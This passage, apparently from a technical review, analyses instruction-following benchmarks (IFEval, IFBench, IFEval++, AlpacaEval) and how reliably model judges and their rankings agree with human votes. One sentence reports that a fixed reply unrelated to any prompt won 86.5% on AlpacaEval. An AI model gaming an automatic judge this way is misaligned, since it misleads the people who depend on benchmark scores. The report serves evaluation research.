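F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision).

For example, a judge that finds 60% of the violations and is right in 80% of its reports scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.69. The table also shows how closely each judge's ranking of the replies matched the correct one, measured by Kendall's tau. In one version of the ranking task, the judge received a list of the constraints, and in the other it compared whole replies without the list.

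| Judge | F1, met | F1, broken | Tau, with list | Tau, without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 | 0.054 |

A high score for met constraints is weak evidence that a judge is good, because the replies met 74.6% of all constraints. A judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.85 on met constraints and zero on broken ones. Llama 3.3 70B does barely better than this on met constraints. The judges differ much more in their scores for broken constraints. These are hard for people too, who scored only 0.744.

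Every judge in the table that was tested both ways ranked replies less accurately without the list, and Llama 3.3 70B was close to random. AlpacaEval's judge works without such a list. The reward model that scored highest on RewardBench 2's subset reached a tau of only 0.133 on IF-RewardBench, so its success did not carry over to a wider range of constraints.

In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human annotators labelled 653 constraints in 141 replies from a small Qwen model, marking 555 as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as broken. In one example, the instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The reply has two sentences but ends with "a lone tree", which breaks the ban.

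Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge when most constraints are met. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but answering "met" every time would score 85.0% (555 of 653). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower accuracy, 82.8%, but was better at telling the three labels apart. Its average F1 across them was 0.637, compared with 0.598 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 0.31 for always answering "met".

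Judges did worst on constraints that were only partly met. Most judges marked these as fully met more often than they labelled them correctly. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 33 such cases, but the tendency to be too generous appeared in most judges.

### Which constraints judges get wrong most often

In IF-RewardBench, model judges were most reliable on numerical and format constraints, such as a required number of items or a required layout. They were least reliable on style constraints and on "situation" constraints, which depend on social context. The gap between model judges and people was also widest on these two types. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit these constraints, because a reply can be formal or tactful to different degrees.

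Constraints were also harder to judge in combination, especially when one depended on another or applied only under a certain condition. Judges did worse on instructions with more constraints and on replies from stronger models, which tend to be more alike in quality. A judge that works well on replies from weak models may therefore be less reliable on replies from the best ones.

Lee and colleagues measured how stable judges' verdicts were, rather than how accurate. When they rearranged the judge's prompt or reworded a reply without changing which requirements it met, several judges changed their verdicts most often on faithfulness (staying true to a text supplied with the prompt). Some judges' verdicts on facts and plausibility were also unstable.

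The good results on numerical constraints and the poor results in RewardBench 2 come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Wen and colleagues asked judges about a named constraint, whereas Malik and colleagues asked them for the best reply or an overall rating and used unusual constraints that may require checking every word or sentence. Judges may also still count less accurately than a program, even though numerical constraints are the easiest type for them. A test can leave counting to a program, but the judge must still assess things like style and social context, where it is weakest.

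### Which errors average out

Some of a judge's errors change from one run to the next. Lee and colleagues asked each judge about the same constraints five times, with some randomness in its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning gave different answers on 2.9% of the constraints, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on 14.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%. For most judges, changing the prompt's layout altered fewer verdicts than repeating the question did. These layout changes corrected errors about as often as they introduced them.

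Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements can remove this kind of error, but Wen and colleagues found that the improvement soon levels off. GLM-4.6's tau for ranking replies rose from 0.422 to 0.484 with five votes and was 0.480 with nine. Qwen-3-32B's rose only from 0.285 to 0.298 at best. Most of the gap between these judges and people therefore came from errors that the judges made repeatedly.

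A repeated error may not change a ranking if it affects all models equally. Suppose two models, A and B, write otherwise equally good replies, but A breaks a constraint in 10% of them and B in 30%. A judge that notices 60% of violations would penalise A in 6% of its replies and B in 18%. The gap shrinks, but A still ranks higher.

The models' order can change if breaking the constraint makes a reply more attractive to the judge. For example, a model that ignores a 100-word limit has more room to explain photosynthesis. If the judge overlooks the limit, the model avoids a penalty and gains credit for the fuller explanation. The judge's preferences for style and for its own replies similarly favour the same models on prompt after prompt, so adding prompts makes the win rate more precise without reducing the bias.

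Using several judges can reduce errors that adding more prompts cannot. In the table from Dubois and colleagues, Claude led Mistral by 15.1 points when Claude was the judge and by 2.0 when Mistral was. The average of these two leads is about 8.6 points, close to the 7.7 found with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. This is only one case, and averaging would not remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for polished replies. Dubois and colleagues suggest correcting for features that a program can measure, such as the use of lists, by adding a term to the regression that already corrects for length.

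Such corrections do not protect against every weakness. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* reports that a fixed reply, unrelated to any prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

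## Whether IFEval scores carry over to new instructions

A developer can raise a model's IFEval score by training it on the 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests. The score may then overstate how well the model follows other instructions. Because a checker scores the replies, making them longer or more polished doesn't raise the score.

### Overfitting to constraint types

A model is overfitted to a set of constraint types if it meets them much more reliably than other constraints of similar difficulty. For example, a model trained on thousands of prompts with "use no commas" might explain photosynthesis without a comma but fail when a user forbids hyphens.

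Overfitting to constraint types is different from contamination, in which the model saw the test prompts during training. Rewriting the prompts helps expose contamination, because memorised answers no longer fit, but it doesn't expose overfitting, because the new prompts still use the constraint types the model trained on. Changing only the task has the same limitation. For example, MathIF attaches 15 IFEval-style constraint types to 420 mathematics problems, according to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026). A test needs new constraint types to show whether a model has learned to follow constraints in general.

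This kind of overfitting is easy with IFEval because its templates and checkers are public. A developer can create a practically unlimited supply of prompts by taking any task and adding a constraint from the list with a new number or keyword, then use the checker to grade the replies. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) usually generated 60,000 to 100,000 prompts per experiment this way, using IFEval's constraint types and some of their own. They also cite the technical report on Nvidia's language model Nemotron-4 340B, which describes training data built from IFEval's constraints.

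Such training is legitimate, and a model that learns to keep to word limits becomes more useful. But the resulting score doesn't measure instruction following in general.

### IFBench and its 58 new types

Pyatkin and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built IFBench to test models on constraints that IFEval doesn't contain. They collected ideas from people who use language models and wrote other constraints themselves to cover skills such as counting and copying. They kept only the constraints that a Python program could check.

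| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 14 | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | Count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7 |
| Count | 9 | Mention at least a set number of people's names |
| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence longer than the last by a set number of words |
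| Copy | 3 | Copy the words between two given positions in the prompt |

The test has 300 prompts. The custom constraints come with their own tasks. For the other prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues added constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. These requests were left out of the public version of WildChat, so models were unlikely to have trained on them. People checked that each constraint suited its request. A different 2025 benchmark, which tests reward models, is also called IFBench.

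The project's code repository, allenai's *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, lists early scores on both tests. The IFBench scores are generally prompt-level loose accuracy.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95.0% | 69.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.3% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 52.3% |

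Four of the six models scored above 80% on IFEval and below 50% on IFBench. Models with similar IFEval scores could also differ widely on IFBench. For example, o3 led Claude 4 Sonnet by less than 4 points on IFEval but by 27 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints.

### Unfamiliar or simply harder?

The gap alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because the new constraints are also harder. A model can satisfy IFEval's ban on commas by following one simple rule throughout, but it has to plan every word to alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables, as IFBench asks. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging constraints, and they report no human scores to show how hard the two tests are for people. Even a model with no special training on either test would probably do worse on IFBench.

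Scores within IFBench suggest that difficulty matters a great deal. The DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 8B, a small open model from the Allen Institute, scored 45.3% on count constraints and 35.2% on format constraints, but only 13.3% on sentence constraints and 7.0% on word constraints. None of these types is in IFEval, so their absence from it cannot by itself explain the differences. Familiarity may still explain part of them, since a few count constraints resemble IFEval's word limits.

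Separating the two explanations requires changing the instructions a model is trained on while keeping the test the same. Pyatkin and colleagues did this in several experiments with the same version of Tülu, using the checkers' results as the reward. They wrote another 29 types of constraint, called IFTrain, for this training.

In one experiment, the model was trained on all 29 IFTrain types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's types. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the number of IFEval types made less difference to the IFBench score. Training on IFEval's types thus helped most on IFEval, as expected if the model overfits to them.

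Another experiment kept IFEval's instruction types but changed the numbers in them. For "at most N sentences", for example, N ranged from 1 to 20 in the test and from 20 to 40 in training. Models trained on such separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

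Every model took the same test, so difficulty cannot explain this result. Models can therefore overfit to the specific numbers within a familiar type of instruction. But most replies already have fewer than 30 sentences, so at least for the sentence limit, a model may instead earn the reward without learning to control its length.

Pyatkin and colleagues also left one group of IFEval constraints at a time out of training. Leaving out the length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out letter case or format hardly changed it. Before training, the model scored 68.6% on length and 79.3% on keywords, compared with 82.9% on letter case and 94.2% on format. Training on the other groups apparently did not make up for leaving out those where the model was weakest.

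### How much carries over after varied training

Training on a wide range of types did improve results on new ones. These are the scores of the same version of Tülu before and after the full training, which used IFTrain's and IFEval's types but not IFBench's:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, count | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench, format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
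| IFBench, sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench, words | 7.0% | 48.1% |

The model's AlpacaEval score fell, but its 19-point gain on IFBench shows that it didn't merely learn a fixed list of constraints. However, some of IFBench's constraints resemble those in IFTrain. Both sets include the instruction to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. IFTrain also has a constraint requiring one palindrome, and IFBench has one requiring at least ten. Part of the gain may therefore come from practising similar constraints.

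Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt also gave better results on both IFBench and IFEval than training with up to three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two constraints and IFEval prompts at most three.

A comparison of two training methods shows how misleading a gain on IFEval can be. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and checkers for reinforcement learning and for DPO, with the checkers sorting replies into chosen and rejected ones for DPO. Starting from the version of Tülu already trained with DPO, reinforcement learning reached 89.7% on IFEval and further DPO reached 79.7%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, so the lead shrank from 10 points to 1.3, or about four prompts.

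Pyatkin and colleagues found the opposite pattern in models that wrote out their reasoning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, starting from the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It reached 88.2% on IFEval, 4 points below the trained Tülu model, but 54.1% on IFBench, nearly 10 points above it. They conclude that reasoning helps a model handle new constraints. But the two models had different starting points, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

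Together, the experiments show that some of what a model learns from IFEval's constraints applies only to those constraints. They don't show how much of Claude 4 Sonnet's 49-point gap comes from overfitting and how much from harder constraints. To measure that, researchers would need new constraint types as difficult as the old ones, such as a ban on hyphens to match the ban on commas.

### IFBench scores in 2026

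Scores on IFBench have since risen sharply. *IFBench Benchmark*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs each of 294 prompts five times and reports prompt-level loose accuracy. With so few prompts, a score near 83% has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so these three models are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its overall index in June 2026 because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough.

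Developers can now generate practice material for IFBench as easily as for IFEval, because its 58 templates and their checkers are public. Allenai's *IFBench*, a collection of datasets, also includes the 300 test prompts and about 95,000 training prompts. These scores could mean that models have become much better at following unfamiliar constraints, or that they were trained on these ones.

*LIFT* (2026), which introduces another test of instruction following, still describes IFBench as a counter to overfitting because its instruction types are held out from training. They are held out only if a model's developers chose not to train on them. A researcher who trains a model on IFTrain alone can still use IFBench to measure how well the training carries over to new types, but a score for a commercial model with undisclosed training data is harder to interpret.

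### Ten versions of every prompt

IFEval++, the extended test by Dong and colleagues, keeps IFEval's types of constraint and varies the prompts. Their earlier small experiment with Qwen3 8B suggested that such variation matters. They varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten. Even a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail.

For IFEval++, a language model wrote nine variants of each of the 541 prompts, three of each kind. Take the prompt for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words:

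- A reworded variant asks for a "blog-style article" on the same subject, with the same limit.
- A variant with an extra requirement also asks for a blank line between paragraphs. The checker ignores this addition and tests only the original limit.
- A variant with changed settings asks for around 450 words. If a constraint has no settings, as with JSON output, the task changes instead.

A second language model, GPT-5-mini, screened the variants for faults. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately faulty prompts, it caught all but three.

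A model passes a group only if its replies to the original prompt and all nine variants meet every constraint. The all-variants score, which Dong and colleagues call reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups that the model passes. They tested 46 models, and every one scored lower on this measure than on IFEval.

Some of this drop is automatic, because passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one. If a model passes each prompt with probability p, and its failures are independent, it passes all ten with probability p¹⁰. For GPT-5, that is 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%.

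| Model | IFEval | Expected for ten independent passes | All-variants score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 44% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 18% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% |

Every model in the table did better than independent failures would predict, so its failures must cluster in certain groups. GPT-5 failed about 22 of the original prompts and 117 groups, so it passed the original but failed at least one of the nine variants in about 95 groups. Some of these failures could be due to faulty variants that the screening missed. Dong and colleagues argue that most groups must be valid because GPT-5 passed 78.4% of them, but the validity of the other 21.6% remains uncertain.

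A fairer measure is how often a model that passes an original IFEval prompt also passes a single variant of it. Dong and colleagues publish the share of cases in which a model passes both, and dividing that share by the model's IFEval score gives this rate. It is 97% or 98% for GPT-5, depending on the kind of variant, and between 79% and 82% for Qwen3-0.6B. A strong model's success on an IFEval prompt therefore usually carries over to a similar prompt with the same type of constraint.

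Rewording the prompts lowered scores the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded variants in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for changed settings and 86.5% for extra requirements. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the figures were 88.9%, 80.6% and 80.0%. If these models had memorised answers to the original prompts, rewording should have lowered their scores more. The other variants may have scored lower partly because they are harder, since an extra requirement gives the model more to do and a changed setting can be stricter, as when "at least 400" words becomes "around 450 words".

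IFEval is a fairly good guide to the order of models on IFEval++, except among models with similar scores. For the 26 open-weight models, the published scores give a Spearman correlation of about 0.89 between the two rankings. Dong and colleagues emphasise that the all-variants score changes the order, and Gemma-3-27B rises from 17th to 7th. But the models ranked 2nd to 8th on IFEval++ are only 2.2 points apart, so a small difference in score can move a model several places.

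Developers can also train for the variants. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on other variants of IFEval's prompts, after removing any that exactly matched test prompts. The model's all-variants score rose above 45%, whereas training on Alpaca's general instructions lowered it slightly. A high score on IFEval++, like one on IFEval, may therefore reflect practice on closely related prompts.

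### Instructions that go against trained habits

A model may also fail because an instruction conflicts with what it learned to do in training. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and the rest in English. Its eight types of instruction include writing code without comments, making a set number of spelling mistakes, and giving ten pieces of advice in one paragraph instead of a list. Another type asks the model to answer exactly five of ten easy questions correctly.

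Model judges grade the replies. Zhang and colleagues chose a judge and a prompt format for each type of instruction, which raised agreement with human experts from 88% to 98%. The 98% may be somewhat too high if they measured it on the same replies they used to choose the judges.

On the English questions in Inverse IFEval, o3 scored 75.7% and GPT-5 scored 73.7%. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 40.3% and fell from 5th place on IFEval to 15th on Inverse IFEval. The version of this model that reasons before answering scored 54.2%. o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top on both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rankings make its 65.4% in the IFBench repository look suspicious, and the low figure may reflect how that test was run.

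Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to habits from fine-tuning, such as always writing tidy lists. Some results fit this explanation. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on the English questions that required deliberately wrong answers, although giving a wrong answer to an easy question takes no special skill. But Zhang and colleagues did not vary any model's training, so they cannot separate habit from difficulty as directly as the Tülu experiments could.

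One of the eight types also tests whether a model notices an error in the question. Every option in a multiple-choice question is wrong, and the model is supposed to say so. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B did so in 5.9% of the English cases, compared with 34.8% for the Instruct version. A model that picks an option has missed the error, but it has arguably done what the user asked.

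## How far the two scores rank models alike

IFEval and AlpacaEval mostly separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, but they often rank models of similar strength differently. In a 2025 comparison of 23 models, IFEval's ranking was also closer than AlpacaEval's to the ranking from people's votes on Chatbot Arena, although IFEval's checkers don't test most of what those people were judging.

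### AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena in 2024

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues compared the 38 models that appeared on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, and found that length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. At 0.94, a model's positions in the two lists typically differ by about four places, and at 0.98 by about two. The evidence for the improvement was only suggestive, with a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

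Three other papers from 2024 found lower correlations for the length-controlled score. Each introduced a rival test, which gave the researchers a reason to show AlpacaEval's weaknesses. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, which introduced Arena-Hard, used 20 of the highest-ranked models and a style-controlled ranking based on difficult English prompts. *Auto-Arena*, in which models question each other and a committee of models votes, used nine models. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* used ten models.

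| Study | Models | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | 0.98 |
| *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* | 20 | 0.88 |
| *Auto-Arena* | 9 | 0.82 |
| *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* | 10 | 0.30 |

The last figure, 0.30, is very uncertain because it comes from only ten models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models in such comparisons, because with fewer the result depends heavily on which models are included.

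### The 2025 study of 23 models

Liu and colleagues compared several tests with Chatbot Arena's rankings of 18 April 2025. Their main results use the style-controlled ranking, and an appendix repeats the analysis with the ordinary one.

| Test | Style-controlled ranking | Ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| IFEval, strict | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 0.761 | 0.839 |
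| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval and loose IFEval together | 0.925 | 0.950 |

The last row orders the models by their average rank on the two tests. Adding AlpacaEval to IFEval barely increased agreement with the style-controlled ranking (from 0.919 to 0.925), but helped more with the ordinary ranking.

Two things changed between the studies, so the fall from 0.98 to 0.746 does not mean that AlpacaEval became worse at ranking the same models. One change was the reference ranking. The 2025 study used the style-controlled ranking, which did not exist at the time of the earlier study. Using the ordinary ranking, as the earlier study did, raises the 2025 figure to 0.815, which accounts for roughly a third of the fall.

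The models also changed. The 2024 leaderboard ranged from small open models with win rates near 2% to GPT-4 Turbo at 50%. The 2025 set included stronger models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B, and fewer very weak ones. Liu and colleagues found that every test of this kind correlated less well with Chatbot Arena than its developers had reported at release, and they think this is probably because the models were stronger. They did not test this explanation, for example by repeating the 2024 comparison with the old models and the new reference.

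Length control also brought no benefit in this sample. The raw win rate agreed slightly more closely with both references, by 0.015 and 0.024, but these differences are far too small to show that length control does harm.

Arena-Hard also uses a model as judge and predicted votes about as well as IFEval did, so the results don't show that model judges are bad at predicting votes in general. AlpacaEval may have done worse because its instructions are simpler, or because its judge and baseline are old.

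IFEval's lead over AlpacaEval is uncertain. If the two were equally good predictors, a gap as large as the one between IFEval's 0.919 and AlpacaEval's 0.746 would appear in about 2% of samples of 23 models, by a standard approximation. With the ordinary ranking, the scores are 0.893 and 0.815, and a gap that large would appear in about a quarter of samples. Both estimates treat the models as independent, but the 23 models come from only seven developers, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

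### IFEval against AlpacaEval

The paper does not report how well IFEval and AlpacaEval agree with each other, but its table of scores is enough to calculate it. Ranking the 23 models by IFEval and by length-controlled win rate, and adding up the squared differences in rank, gives 741. Therefore

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × 741 / (23 × 528) = 0.63.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. The two tests rank 69 of the 253 pairs of models, or 27%, in opposite orders.

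One clear reversal involves Llama-3.3-70B, from Meta, and Mistral-Small-24B, from the French company Mistral:

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 38.6% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 39.7% | 45.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 62.9% | 70.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, style-controlled | 37th | 71st |

Both gaps are too large to be sampling error. The 12.2-point lead on IFEval is about six times its standard error, and the 10.0-point lead on AlpacaEval is about four times its standard error. On the photosynthesis prompt, Llama would be more likely to stay under 100 words, and Mistral to write the explanation the judge prefers.

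These results are compatible because the tests have few kinds of instruction in common. For instance, only three of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions state a length, so it barely tests whether a model can keep to a word limit.

Arena-Hard's judge ranked this pair in the same order as AlpacaEval's, but human votes put Llama well ahead. Across all 69 reversals, the style-controlled ranking matched IFEval in 46 and AlpacaEval in 22, and one was a tie. In one of those 22, GPT-4o-mini trails Llama-3.1-70B on IFEval (84.3% to 87.9%) but leads on AlpacaEval (49.2% to 35.6%) and ranks higher in Chatbot Arena (37th to 56th).

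Most of the disagreement involves Meta's Llama models. In 45 of the 69 reversals, a Llama model beats another developer's model on IFEval and loses to it on AlpacaEval, and the opposite never happens. Without Meta's six models, the correlation between the two tests rises from 0.63 to 0.84. This pattern was noticed only after looking at the data, so it needs to be confirmed on other models.

Length control contributes to the disagreement between the IFEval and AlpacaEval rankings. It raised the AlpacaEval scores of the Claude and GPT models by 10 to 19 points but changed the Llama models' scores by only −1 to +6, so the Llama models fell relative to the others. Without length control, AlpacaEval win rates have a correlation of 0.80 with IFEval scores.

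The table cannot show whether the Llama models are unusually good at following constraints or whether AlpacaEval undervalues their replies. Both may be true, since Chatbot Arena ranks five of the six lower than IFEval does and higher than AlpacaEval does. It gives the sixth the same rank as AlpacaEval does.

### Why a checker of formats predicts human votes

IFEval most likely correlates highly with Chatbot Arena because larger and better trained models tend to be better at most things, including both explaining photosynthesis and avoiding commas. A test of one ability therefore also gives information about the other.

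Tests with quite different content often rank models alike. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), IFEval and EQ-Bench, a test of how well models understand emotions, had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so they put about 90% of pairs of models in the same order. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests.

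Liu and colleagues also studied their own test, AlignEval, which shows a model two existing replies and checks whether it picks the same one as a stronger judge. AlignEval does not score any replies written by the tested model, but its two versions had correlations of 0.856 and 0.885 with the style-controlled ranking, well above AlpacaEval's.

A common cause could also explain the agreement between IFEval and AlpacaEval. If they agreed only because each partly reflects the general strength that Chatbot Arena measures, their correlation should be close to the product of their correlations with Chatbot Arena, 0.919 × 0.746 = 0.69. The actual correlation is slightly lower, at 0.63, so there is no sign that AlpacaEval's judge rewards the skill that IFEval tests. For the raw win rate, the product is 0.70 and the actual correlation is 0.80, but this difference could be due to chance.

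A model's general strength does not fully explain its test scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fitted a one-factor statistical model to a Hugging Face leaderboard that includes IFEval. The fit was acceptable only after the paper allowed some pairs of tests to be related beyond the shared factor. IFEval had an extra positive link with a mathematics test, which the paper attributes to both tests requiring technical notation, and a negative one with GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

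Following constraints may also affect votes directly. Visitors to Chatbot Arena sometimes ask for a particular length or format, and a model that ignores the request may lose the vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes an "instruction following" category for such prompts and shows that its size depends on which language model labels them, because DeepSeek-V3 assigned fewer prompts to it. Measuring the link between constraints and votes would require comparing IFEval's correlation with votes on these prompts to its correlation with votes on all the others.

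A common cause explains why IFEval predicts votes at all, but not why it predicted them better than AlpacaEval did. One possibility is that both tests measure general strength with some error, and that AlpacaEval's error is larger because its judge favors certain styles.

Chance may also have raised the correlation of 0.919, which comes from 23 models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.97, and even the low end is a strong correlation.

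### Why the spread of models matters

A common cause produces high correlations only when the models differ widely in strength. Suppose that each test score is the sum of a model's general strength and an independent effect specific to that test. If strength has variance V and each specific effect has variance 1, the correlation between two tests is

V / (V + 1).

The correlation is 0.8 for a mixed group of weak and strong models with V = 4, but only 0.2 for a group of similar models with V = 0.25, even though the tests are the same. This formula gives the Pearson correlation, but rank correlations behave in much the same way.

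The scores from Liu and colleagues show the effect when the 23 models are split by their position in Chatbot Arena:

| Models | IFEval and AlpacaEval | IFEval and Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 12 highest | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 11 lowest | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

These figures are calculated from the published scores, using length-controlled win rates. The first row differs slightly from the paper's own results, perhaps because of a difference in IFEval grading, which is not specified in the table of scores.

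Among the top 12 models, the order on IFEval is almost no help in predicting the order on AlpacaEval. With so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6, but all three correlations fall in the same way. Both tests still separate a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash from one like Gemma 2 2B, which scores 30 points lower on IFEval and 24 lower on AlpacaEval.

*IFMTBench* (2026) reports the same effect for a test of translation under constraints, such as using a given glossary or keeping a document's layout. Across 15 models, from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, IFEval scores had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on the translation test. Among the eight models that translated best, the correlation was 0.65, which is not clearly different from zero with so few models. The paper concludes that the 0.92 mostly reflects model size,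 since the smallest models come last on every test and the largest come first.

The 0.919 figure is therefore of limited use to anyone choosing a model in 2026. The highest-ranked model in the 2025 study was only tenth in Chatbot Arena at the time, and leading models' IFEval scores have since clustered above 90%. The study gives no reason to expect that a lead of one or two points at that level predicts which model people will prefer.

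### Nine versions of one model

Developers often face an even narrower choice, between versions of one model that differ only in training settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train nine such versions of each of several models, one for each combination of three learning rates and three values of β. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting version.

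They then ranked the nine versions with four tests that use a model judge: length-controlled AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a simulated Chatbot Arena in which the judge replaces the voters. The table gives the Spearman correlations for three Llama models, with the judge from the Qwen family:

| Pair of tests | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard | 0.95 | 0.88 | −0.28 |
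| AlpacaEval and MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.42 |
| AlpacaEval and simulated arena | 0.73 | 0.88 | −0.17 |
| Arena-Hard and MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard and simulated arena | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| MT-Bench and simulated arena | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

For the two smaller models, AlpacaEval agreed with the other tests. At 8 billion parameters, its correlations with them were negative, although the other tests agreed closely with one another. With only nine versions to compare, none of the three negative correlations is clearly below zero, but all three are far below the correlations among the other tests. These results suggest that AlpacaEval measured something different at this size, but they don't show that it reliably reversed the ranking.

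Size alone is probably not the reason. The 8B model comes from a different Llama release than the other two, and in the same study every pair of these tests agreed to some extent for all five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each version came from a single training run, so repeating the training might change the order.

Mahadik and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's method may be responsible, because AlpacaEval is the only one of the four tests that calculates a preference from the probabilities of a single token. They present this as a hypothesis, since the tests also use different prompts and baselines. For instance, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench compared each version with the model before DPO, while AlpacaEval compared it with a GPT-4 reference. AlpacaEval also corrects its score for length, so settings that mainly lengthened the replies could have gained less on it. No human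 raters judged the replies, so the study cannot show which test was right.

The same experiments support the idea that general strength produces much of the agreement between tests. Mahadik and colleagues also used seven tests without a judge, including IFEval and tests of mathematics and science. Across versions of the same Qwen3 model, the average correlation between pairs of these tests ranged from −0.10 to 0.27, depending on the model's size. Because these versions share an underlying model, they differ much less in general strength than the 156 models whose scores mostly reflected one factor.

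The settings made a difference even though agreement was low. For Qwen3-4B, the best version would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of chat comparisons. But the learning rate with the best average on the seven tests without a judge was five times the one with the best average on the four chat tests. A developer would therefore have chosen a different model depending on which group of tests they used.

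*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that even Chatbot Arena's scores slightly understate the gap between versions or sizes of the same model, by about 9% on a log-odds scale. Where the scores imply a 60% chance of winning, the corrected figure would be about 61%. The correction hardly changes the overall ranking. To choose between versions trained with different settings, Mahadik and colleagues recommend using several chat tests, checking the other tests one by one for losses, and asking people to judge a sample of replies when two model judges disagree.

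## How training for one score changes the other

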